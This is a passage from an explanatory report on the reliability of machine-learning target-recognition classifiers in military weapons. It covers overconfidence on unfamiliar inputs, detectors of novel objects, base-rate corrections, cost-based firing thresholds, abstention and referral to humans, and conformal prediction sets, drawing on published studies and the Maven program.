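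In Britain, the main policy is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024). It makes reliability one of five principles for military AI and covers quality, safety and assurance, according to a summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. The second part of the policy, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, part of a training tool created with the ministry's research laboratory. Another part of that tool, *Principles into Practice*, includes questions for project teams about how they will set "clear and measurable performance targets" across different operational scenarios, and how rigorous testing must be when lives are at stake.

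A performance requirement for a classifier that helps decide when to fire needs an error rate, a statistical confidence level and a rule for counting trials. For example, testers might have to show with 95% confidence that the classifier labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft as missiles with a score above the firing threshold, counting each flight once and reporting each sensor angle separately.

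## Why classifiers are confident about things they have not seen

In 2021 the U.S. Air Force described a test of an experimental program for recognizing missiles. The program did well on data showing one surface-to-surface missile, viewed at a slant. It was right only about 25% of the time on data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

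Little about the test's design is public, and the article does not give the number of images, the type of classifier or how the testers measured its confidence. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders cannot tell which change hurt performance most.

Simpson blamed the result on the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that programs become brittle when developers train them on too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. This imbalance is harder to fix for missiles than for pedestrians, because developers cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

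Unsuitable training data explains why the accuracy fell, but not why the confidence stayed at 90%. A better program could have made the same mistakes with low scores, which would have warned its users. Most common classifiers do not reliably give their mistakes low scores, partly because of how they compute them.

### How an unfamiliar object gets a high score

A classifier's scores must add up to 1, even for an object that belongs to none of its classes. An even split would be a useful warning, but one class often scores far higher than the rest.

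When a classifier has two classes, widening the gap between their raw numbers from 3 to 9 raises the top score from 0.95 to 0.9999. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that in a very common type of network, this gap keeps growing as an input moves away from the training data.

These networks use ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class's raw number follows a straight-line formula. If all of an input's values are multiplied by 2, then by 3, and so on, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on, each raw number changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading classes change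 at exactly the same rate, one class's lead keeps growing and its score approaches 1. If the lead is 3 at some large multiple, it will be about 9 at three times that multiple.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it divides the gap by a fixed number, and the gap still grows, only more slowly. Rejecting answers with low scores does not help either, since these scores are high. Some classifiers do avoid this flaw. Hein and colleagues also proved that if the raw numbers depend on how close an input is to stored training examples, the scores become nearly equal far from those examples.

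The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. To test whether the problem persisted, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. All four of their ordinary classifiers still assigned confidence above 95% to more than 98% of these images.

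The near-vertical images in the Air Force test were real views of missiles, so extreme distance from the training images probably doesn't explain the program's confidence. A simpler explanation is that training rewards large gaps on the training images and usually doesn't penalize them on anything else. One classifier in the 2018 study had learned to recognize ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new photographs of those and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers.

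### Familiar objects in new conditions

An input can be unfamiliar because the object is new or because a known object appears in new conditions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues studied both in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). To simulate new conditions, they distorted standard test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They compared several methods of producing confidence scores.

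Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, with every method tested. On one dataset of small photographs, an uncorrected network had an expected calibration error of at least 0.29 in the worst quarter of the distorted test sets. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images reduced that figure to 0.18, and an ensemble of ten networks reduced it to 0.11. On data on online ad clicks, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

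An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. Their answers tend to match on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so averaging the answers lowers confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles did best on most measures and that five networks could provide most of the benefit.

Ensembles were still badly overconfident when the objects themselves were new. In a test on DNA from 10 known and 60 unknown kinds of bacteria, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence score of at least 0.9 were right, even with the best method.

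### How detectors of unfamiliar inputs work

Developers can add a detector that checks whether an input resembles the training data, instead of trying to make the confidence score itself reliable. Researchers study this problem under several names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers together. A detector typically computes one number for each input and flags the input if that number falls on the wrong side of a cutoff.

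The simplest detector for unfamiliar objects flags anything whose top classifier score is below, say, 0.80. It catches an object that looks halfway between a truck and a tank but misses every unfamiliar object that gets a high score.

An energy detector also takes account of how large the raw numbers are. It raises e to the power of each raw number, adds the results and takes the natural logarithm of the sum. Raw numbers of 12 and 9 produce the same top score as 4 and 1, namely 0.95, but the logarithms are 12.05 and 4.05. If familiar objects usually come out near 12, a result of 4 is suspicious. (Strictly speaking, the energy is this result with a minus sign.)

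A third method measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Features are the list of numbers the network reduces an image to before its final layer computes the raw numbers. This method can expose an unfamiliar object even when the network gives it a very high score, but only if the features capture what is different about the object. A network that learned to separate tanks from trucks by their tracks and wheels may have no feature that distinguishes an army truck from a bus.

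Testers usually report two figures for a detector. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar input as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

The other figure is the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance. Testers set the cutoff so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. This figure is usually more useful to a reviewer, because a high AUROC can make a detector seem better than it is. When Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on house numbers and tested it on photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUROC was 0.94, but the detector accepted 35% of the photographs.

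### Easy cases and near look-alikes

Results depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. Hein and colleagues tried to fix the overconfidence by training their classifiers on noise images as well as real ones, with a penalty for any answer other than an even split. For the classifier of animals and vehicles, the remedy had these effects:

| Unfamiliar images | Average confidence before | After | Share accepted before | After |
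|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 | 78% | 12% |
| Photographs of other everyday things | 0.76 | 0.76 | 72% | 71% |

The remedy worked perfectly on noise and well on house numbers, but it did almost nothing for photographs that resembled the training images. A manufacturer who tested only on noise and house numbers could honestly report excellent results. For a weapon, the dangerous cases are more like the photographs, because an unfamiliar truck looks much more like a familiar truck than like random noise.

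In *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025) report a preliminary test on ordinary photographs. They trained a classifier on six kinds of animals, then tested it with airplanes, cars, ships and trucks as unknown objects. Animals and machines do not look much alike, yet the AUROC was only 0.87. Given one animal and one machine, the detector would rate the machine as more likely to be a known object about one time in eight.

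### Unknown vehicles in radar images

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, ran a more relevant test with radar images. They trained their networks to recognize ten types of target vehicle and to reject three other types. The test also included vehicles that had not appeared in training, which they call "confusers".

Real radar images are expensive, so most of the training images came from a simulator. Flynn and colleagues varied the number of real images they added, from none to 250, and compared a single network with an ensemble of 25:

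| Training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on targets alone | Accuracy with confusers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 1 | 0.82 | 43% | 41% |
| Simulated only | 25 | 0.80 | 35% | 32% |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 71% |
| Simulated plus 250 real | 25 | 0.95 | 92% | 74% |

In the last row, the system is right 92% of the time if every vehicle it meets is one of its ten targets, but only 74% of the time if it must also reject vehicles that are not targets, called confusers. Combining the networks in a more elaborate way raised the 74% to 76%. In many of the errors, the system labeled a confuser as one of two particular targets. If one of those targets were an enemy missile launcher, a crew would get frequent false reports of launchers.

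The results also show that ensembles do not always help. When the networks had trained only on simulated images, combining 25 of them made every figure worse, because the networks made the same errors and averaging reinforced them. Adding 250 real images to a single network's training data helped far more.

Flynn and colleagues do not report the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance. In the 2018 tests on photographs, a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.955 accepted 23% of unfamiliar images. The rate for the radar system could be higher or lower, so a buyer should ask for it and ask how the testers defined it. Flynn and colleagues count a correctly flagged unfamiliar input as a "true positive", whereas Hein and colleagues use the term for an accepted familiar image. Reversing the terms leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes what the false-positive rate measures.

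### Unknown vehicles in infrared images

For their main test, Cuellar and colleagues used infrared images that the U.S. Army had released for developing target recognition. The images show 11 types of vehicle and equipment, from tanks and armored personnel carriers to a pickup truck and an SUV. A first network classified each image, and a second, trained on the same known types, scored how familiar the object was. The system multiplied the two results and labeled the object unknown if the product was too low. With this method, developers need no examples of unknown objects.

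They divided the 11 types in three ways:

| Known types | Unknown types | AUROC | Accuracy on known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven military types | Pickup, SUV, T-72 tank, ZSU-23 antiaircraft vehicle | 0.90 | 83% |
| Five tracked types | Six wheeled types | 0.79 | 79% |
| Six wheeled types | Five tracked types | 0.87 | 70% |

The method and the collection were the same each time, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.90 comes from which vehicles were missing from the training data. Three competing methods did worse in every case, with AUROCs from 0.45 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.80.

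The pickup and the SUV are the most important unknowns in the first test, because civilians drive them. The AUROC of 0.90 covers all four unknown types together, so it could hide poor results for these two. A reviewer should ask for the rejection rate of each civilian type separately.

Cuellar and colleagues also tried a different network design. It raised accuracy on the seven known types from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the AUROC for detecting unknown objects from 0.90 to 0.82. Earlier research had found that more accurate classifiers also tend to be better at rejecting unknown objects, but this result is an exception. A software update that improves accuracy can therefore make a system more likely to mistake an unknown object for a target, so testers need to check both accuracy and the rejection of unknown objects after every update.

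### The limits of small public datasets

Public studies of target recognition often reuse the same few collections, such as MSTAR with its ten vehicle types. Flynn and colleagues built their dataset by adding MSTAR vehicles to another small collection. Such datasets are good for comparing methods, since everyone can use the same images, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a system will fail on unknown objects in war.

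Testing a detector on a few unknown vehicle types proves little about how it will handle others. Suppose it rejects every image of four unknown types. If p is the share of all unknown types on which it would fail, the chance that four randomly chosen types reveal no failure is (1 − p)^4. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 0.53, so even after a perfect result, the detector could plausibly fail on about half of all unknown types. Thousands more images of the same four vehicles would not change this. The calculation also assumes that the types are chosen at random, but testers use the vehicles they can get.

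Collecting more data is expensive because every new target has to appear from many angles and in many conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the Pentagon's Maven program, reports that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. Simulated images are cheaper, but in the radar test a single network trained only on them was right about real targets just 43% of the time. Adding some real images to the training improved its accuracy, but there may be none of an enemy's newest vehicle.

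### Weather, terrain and Maven's accuracy

Maven is the best-known example of models doing worse when conditions change. According to the same review, its models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

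Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 show a similar drop. According to Air Force Times, Maven was about 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, but less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. People also find it harder to recognize vehicles in bad weather, so a fair comparison would need the analysts' results under the same conditions.

Reports of Maven's early performance conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings one week after combat trials began in late 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. These reports could both be true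 if they describe different places or count errors differently. A program can label most real vehicles correctly and still produce mostly false alarms if it also marks many rocks and shadows as vehicles. Neither percentage is very informative without the number of detections and the definition of an error.

Developers can sometimes close the gap by retraining. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says Maven's algorithms were not ready for Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The software then began to find targets. This worked because there were plenty of tanks to photograph and people available to check the results. A weapon that encounters something new in its first minutes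 of combat has neither the images nor the people. Manson also reports that automatic target recognition aboard drones has so far been unsuccessful, partly because deliveries were late and the software was difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

Maven has changed a great deal since 2024, but no newer accuracy figure appears to be public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026, says Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives numbers only for speed and staffing. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, has formal criteria for evaluating such models and has accredited two, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. Outsiders cannot tell from accreditation how often a model is wrong in snow.

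### Camouflage and decoys

An enemy can also make objects unfamiliar on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because all of them are camouflaged.

*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) makes the most confident public case for the technology. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for adopting it too slowly. But Pierson also warns that models trained on fixed datasets can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and practice deception. Secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent models from being updated.

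The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate intelligence analysis from targeting. Pierson writes that analysts often need to know only that an object is a tank or a truck. Targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, which takes much more detailed training data and constant updates. Showing that a model is good enough to direct an analyst's attention therefore doesn't show that it is good enough to support a decision to fire. Pierson adds that there is little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty in operations.

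Decoys cause a different problem from camouflage because they are designed to look like something the classifier already knows. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may therefore fail to flag a good decoy. Testers need to include decoys as a separate category, since good results on unknown vehicles may not carry over to them. A sensor that measures something other than shape, such as heat, may expose a decoy that looks real on camera.

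### Is unfamiliarity the right thing to measure?

All these detectors estimate whether an input resembles the training data, but a crew needs to know whether the label is right, so the detectors arguably measure the wrong thing. A snow-covered tank may look unlike any training image and still get the correct label. A classifier may also regularly confuse two similar trucks even after training on thousands of images of them. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado whose routine descent fit the software's criteria for a missile. A detector might not have flagged that descent as unusual.

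The objection is especially serious for detectors that rely on the classifier's scores or features. If the classifier does not use the detail that distinguishes a bus from an army truck, the detector probably won't use it either.

The detectors are still useful, because nobody can directly measure how often labels are right in conditions for which there are no labeled images. Checking whether new images resemble the training data requires no new labels, and it can show whether earlier test results still apply. In the Air Force test, a flag on the near-vertical images would have warned users that the 90% confidence was not backed by testing, though it would not have supplied the correct labels.

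This is a good reason to act on a flag, but it is no reason to trust an input that the detector accepts. An accepted input may be a decoy, a close look-alike or a familiar object with the wrong label. It may also be a correctly labeled object that is not a lawful target, like the building in Minab.

Testers can make the detector's evaluation more relevant by testing it together with the classifier and the firing threshold. They should include friendly, civilian and decoy objects that were absent from the training data, and count how many are labeled hostile, pass the detector and score above the threshold. That count, reported separately for each type of object, measures the error that could kill someone, which an AUROC does not.

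## Setting the threshold for firing and the rule for abstaining

A threshold for firing has to account for how rare hostile objects are. At the Defense Science Board's 2003 ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to one hostile, if a classifier flagged 99% of hostile objects and 0.1% of friendly ones, only about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

Catching the last 1% of hostile objects would hardly change this figure. To make 99% of the alarms right, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1,000 in a million to about 2.5 in a million. To show by the 3/n rule that the rate was that low, testers would need about 1.2 million independent trials with friendly objects and no false alarms.

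The 4,000-to-1 ratio is an average over a month and a whole region. A battery that has just received warning of a missile launch faces very different odds, and the same classifier then does much better:

| Friendly objects per hostile object | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

A crew that expects an attack will tend to assume it is in the top row. In 1988, the crew of the Vincennes similarly interpreted an airliner's flight as an attack. The assumed ratio should therefore come from evidence, such as another sensor's detection of a launch, and someone should revise it when the raid ends.

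### Correcting a score for the base rate

A calibrated score is accurate only for the mix of objects in the calibration data. If the testers used equal numbers of hostile and friendly objects, a score of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1 that the object is hostile. In a sky with 4,000 friendly objects for every hostile one, dividing those odds by 4,000 gives about 0.25 to 1, or a probability of 0.20.

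For a real probability of 0.99, the classifier would need a score of 0.9999975 on the evenly mixed test set. No test of ordinary size can show whether a score is accurate to that many decimal places.

The correction also depends on a good estimate of the ratio. If planners assume 1,000 friendly objects per hostile one and there are really 4,000, a contact they rate at 0.83 has a true probability of only 0.56. The correction adjusts only for the mix of friendly and hostile objects, so it will not fix the score if friendly aircraft in the war look or fly differently from those in the test.

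### Deriving a threshold from the costs of errors

Even an accurate probability does not settle whether to fire, because the two possible errors have different consequences. Suppose a commander assigns a cost of 100 to shooting a friend and 20 to letting an attacker through. Only the ratio between these invented numbers matters here. If p is the probability that the object is hostile, the expected cost of firing is 100 × (1 − p), and the expected cost of holding fire is 20 × p. Firing costs less when

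100 × (1 − p) < 20 × p

which means when p is above 100/120, or 0.83. In general, the threshold is the cost of a wrong shot divided by the sum of both costs.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the same formula for decisions such as detecting fraud or disease, where the threshold is low because a missed case usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Swapping the two costs here would lower the firing threshold from 0.83 to 0.17.

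The 0.83 threshold applies to the corrected probability, not the raw score. With 4,000 friendly objects per hostile one, a contact reaches 0.83 only if its raw score, calibrated on the evenly mixed test set, is at least about 0.99995. A system that compared the raw score with 0.83 would fire at contacts that were almost certainly friendly.

### Referring doubtful cases

The calculation changes if the system can refer a case to a person. Suppose referral carries a loss of 1, mainly in time and attention, and the person always gets the answer right. Firing then has a lower expected loss than referral only if 100 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 0.99. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than referral only if 20 × p is less than 1, so p must be below 0.05. The system should refer any case where p is between 0.05 and 0.99.

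| Probability that the object is hostile | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98 | 0.4 | 1 | Hold |
| 0.50 | 50 | 10 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 10 | 18 | 1 | Refer, or fire if there is no time |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 1 | Fire |

This is a version of Chow's rule. C. K. Chow developed it in 1957 for machines that read characters, and described the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In its simplest form, the rule treats all errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that if rejecting a case is 0.2 times as bad as an error, a two-class system should answer when the probability of one class is above 0.8 and reject the case otherwise. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96, so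 testers can concentrate on whether the probabilities are accurate near the thresholds.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

People also make mistakes, which makes referral less valuable. Singh and colleagues add the expected loss from human error to the loss assigned to review. If the person is wrong in 5% of cases, the system should refer contacts between 0.25 and 0.98. At 20%, the range narrows to 0.58–0.94. This calculation assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the machine's, but a person who simply accepts the machine's label repeats its errors and so adds no protection.

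Referral is worthwhile when it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose the system refers 40 contacts for every real attacker, and the reviewers prevent three wrong shots, each counted as 100 units of harm. Referral is then worthwhile as long as each case causes less than 300/40, or 7.5, units of harm. The harm may be much lower in a quiet hour, but during a raid each referral delays the others, and it may rise well above 7.5. Testers should measure it at the busiest moment the crew is likely to face.

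### When time runs out

If nobody can answer before the missile would arrive, the system can't refer the decision, and the threshold for firing falls from 0.99 to 0.83. It would then fire on a contact at 0.90 that it would have referred a minute earlier, even though about one in ten such contacts would be friendly.

The arithmetic is correct for the stated costs, but it makes the system more willing to fire when a radio is broken or the crew is overloaded. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had little time and could reach its headquarters for help only through another battery's radio.

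Whoever writes the rules should therefore choose the time-out threshold deliberately. They could keep it at 0.99, especially if nobody has tested the probabilities between 0.83 and 0.99, and accept that more attackers will get through. They could also lower it only for objects on a path toward something the battery must defend.

### Who sets the costs

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, applied this reasoning to air defense. Ralston describes the costs as "subjective judgments" by command authorities. The costs depend on what the attackers are carrying, how vulnerable their likely targets are, how well other defenses could stop them, and the military and political consequences of killing friendly forces.

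Ralston's example uses invented figures and puts an aircraft through four checks: an IFF query, automated recognition of its type, direct observation and a data network. If all four indicate a hostile aircraft, their likelihood ratios multiply to 270, meaning that this combination of results is 270 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one. With nine friendly aircraft per hostile one and Ralston's assumed penalties for errors, the combined ratio must reach 81 before the system declares an aircraft hostile. With 99 friendly aircraft per hostile one, it must reach 891. No combination of results reaches that threshold, so the rule with the lowest expected penalty is never to declare an aircraft hostile.

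Even in the easier case, a cautious system declares few hostile aircraft hostile. With nine friendly aircraft per hostile one, the system declares only 0.06% of friends hostile, but also only 13% of hostiles. It labels most of the other hostiles "unknown-assume enemy", which would not necessarily lead to immediate engagement. When Ralston assumed equal numbers of friends and hostiles and a heavier penalty for missing an attacker, many more combinations led to a hostile declaration.

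One objection is that nobody can sensibly quantify the cost of these errors. In *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*, Laine and Bauer (2008) accept that confusing hostile and friendly targets may be very costly but call the costs difficult to quantify. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) makes the same point about classifiers in general. Many people would also object on moral grounds to measuring a pilot's death and a damaged radar on the same scale.

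Putting numbers on these mistakes is difficult, but any choice of threshold implies a judgment about how bad they are relative to each other. A commander who approves a threshold of 0.90 has treated a wrong shot as nine times as bad as a missed attacker, because 0.90/0.10 is 9. At 0.50, the two are equally bad. Stating the ratio lets other people challenge it and helps them notice when a single penalty covers very different mistakes. If the penalty for shooting down an airliner is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 0.83 to 0.998, so a battery near a civil air route needs a different rule from one in empty desert.

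The alternative is to limit the errors directly. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, chooses thresholds from acceptable error rates and a maximum share of rejected cases, without explicit costs. Commanders may find such limits easier to discuss. But if there are 4,000 friendly aircraft for every attacker, a rule that at most 1% of friendly aircraft may be declared hostile allows up to 40 wrong declarations per attacker. Ralston found that mediocre sensors could keep both kinds of error to 1%, but only by leaving a large fraction of contacts undeclared.

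### How abstention reduces errors

Selective classification means answering only when a confidence score is high enough. Testers usually show its results as a curve of the error rate against coverage, the share of cases answered. They start with the cases in which the classifier is most confident and gradually lower the threshold. On a good curve, the error rate stays low until coverage is high.

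*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested abstention on small photographs of ten kinds of objects. The classifier was wrong on 7.1% of 10,000 test images. When it answered only 84.8% of them, its error rate on those fell to 2.05%. Abstention removed about 530 of the 708 errors, but it also set aside nearly 1,000 correct answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that an earlier study by Geifman and El-Yaniv got the error down to 2% on a much harder collection by answering 60% of cases. In that study, an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the classifier's five best guesses, which would be far too lenient for a weapon.

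*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with an ideal. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, it can answer 90% of cases without an error. Real classifiers fall short partly because they rank some wrong answers above correct ones. Temperature scaling barely changed the ranking in their tests, while ensembles improved it more.

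The threshold needs testing on separate data. Gogulapati wanted to be 95% sure that the error rate among answered cases was below 5%. A single threshold fixed in advance would need about 60 answered cases without an error. But Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of scoring method, threshold and sample size, any of which could have looked good by luck, so the minimum rises to about 171 cases. With 250 labeled images in total, two of the five scoring methods could not meet the target at any threshold.

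The guarantee covers only the average error rate on images like those in the calibration set, not any particular image or a change in conditions. Rabanser and Papernot found that on distorted images, and on tissue samples from a different hospital, abstention no longer reliably set aside the hard cases, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". *Explicit Abstention Knobs* warns that a confidence threshold may smoothly control how often a system answers yet fail to react when the evidence needed for an answer is missing.

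For a firing rule, testers should also plot a separate curve for friendly and civilian objects that the classifier labels hostile.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, such as "missile or aircraft", instead of a single answer. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), and it works with almost any existing classifier.

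Suppose testers have 99 calibration objects of known class. They record the score the classifier gave to each object's true class, and the tenth lowest of these scores is 0.30. For a new object, the prediction set then includes every class with a score of at least 0.30. Scores of 0.90 for missile, 0.07 for aircraft and 0.03 for drone produce the set "missile". Scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 produce "missile or aircraft".

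The set will contain the true class at least 90% of the time because, if the new object is like the others, its true-class score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and so has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest. This holds even if the classifier is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new object and the calibration objects were equally likely to have come in any order. A new sensor, a new theater or a new mix of friendly and hostile objects breaks this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports that the guarantee failed on tissue images from other clinics, and also when only the share of each class changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it, but an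 army rarely has that many labeled images from a war that has just begun.

Statistical corrections for shifted data all need information or assumptions about the shift, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes. Reweighting can correct for a different class mix if the objects within each class look the same as before. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) reports a simulation in which the spread of the data changed as well as the class mix. Coverage fell below the 90% target, even with exactly the right weights for the new mix.

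### What a 90% guarantee can hide

The guarantee is an average over all objects. With 4,000 friendly objects per hostile one, a system that labeled every object "friend" would be right 99.98% of the time and miss every attack.

In practice, conformal prediction can meet its overall coverage target and still fail on a rare class. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) applied it to drug research. The prediction sets met their target of containing the true class 90% of the time overall, but on one dataset they contained it for only 4.2% of the rare, toxic compounds. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in data on finance, medicine and industry. Calibrating each class separately raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

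That remedy needs enough examples of the rare class. To guarantee 99% coverage of hostile objects, testers need at least 99 hostile calibration examples. With fewer, the method can guarantee that coverage only by including "hostile" in every set. Even above the minimum, small samples make the cutoffs erratic and often make the sets too large, as *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) explains.

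Firing whenever the set contains only "hostile" is also risky, because a 90% guarantee for all sets is not a 90% guarantee for sets with one answer. Mehrtens and colleagues give an extreme example with two classes, in which 90% of the sets contain both classes and so satisfy the guarantee, while the other 10% contain only one class, which is always wrong.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) derives the error rate among prediction sets that contain one answer when there are two classes. It is the overall error rate minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of sets with one answer. If the overall error rate is 10%, 2% of the sets are empty and 40% contain one answer, then 0.08/0.40, or 20%, of the single answers are wrong. In real use, the error rate for "hostile" answers alone could be much higher because of the base rate of hostile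 aircraft. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective classification for choosing which answers to accept, which seems right for a decision to fire. Prediction sets are more useful for showing a person which alternatives remain.

Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) tested prediction sets on radar images in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*. They calibrated classifiers with only a small amount of real radar data and produced sets designed to omit the true target no more often than a rate the user chooses. The tests included objects outside the known classes. A set that lists only known classes cannot contain the right answer for such an object, so the system also needs an "unknown" label.

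*Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested prediction sets on aerial photographs of emergencies. The lighting in one picture of a traffic accident resembled a fire, and the set included both labels. A person who sees both knows what to check. In target recognition, *Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead gives each result an "identifiability score" to help users decide whether to accept it.

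### What a system does when it abstains

Abstention does not by itself determine what happens next. The system may hold fire, ask a person, gather more data or issue a warning.

| Response | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The target will still be there later | A real attacker gets through |
| Ask a person | The person has time and information the classifier lacks | Requests pile up, or nobody answers |
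| Gather more data | Another angle or sensor may settle the question | The object arrives first, or the same error recurs |
| Warn | People can take cover, or an aircraft can turn away | The warning goes unheard, and silence proves little |

The choice should depend on the reason for abstaining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where an object fits more than one class, from novelty, where it fits none of them well. A second look may resolve ambiguity, but it is less likely to help with a new type of vehicle, because the classifier has not learned that type. In the method of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, a set with two labels indicates ambiguity and an empty set indicates novelty. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also indicate novelty.

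Target-recognition research has long made a similar distinction. *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems* (Leap, 2008), a dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes a "non-declaration" as a delay until the system has more evidence, and "out-of-library" as a separate label for target types the system has not encountered. A display that shows both as "unknown" hides information the operator needs.

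The threshold for issuing a warning can be much lower than the threshold for firing. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for sending troops to shelter for nothing and 20 for failing to warn them of an attack. The warning should then go out when the probability of an attack is above 0.005. A contact can therefore justify a siren and an urgent referral even when the probability is too low to justify firing.

### Planned strikes and ships under attack

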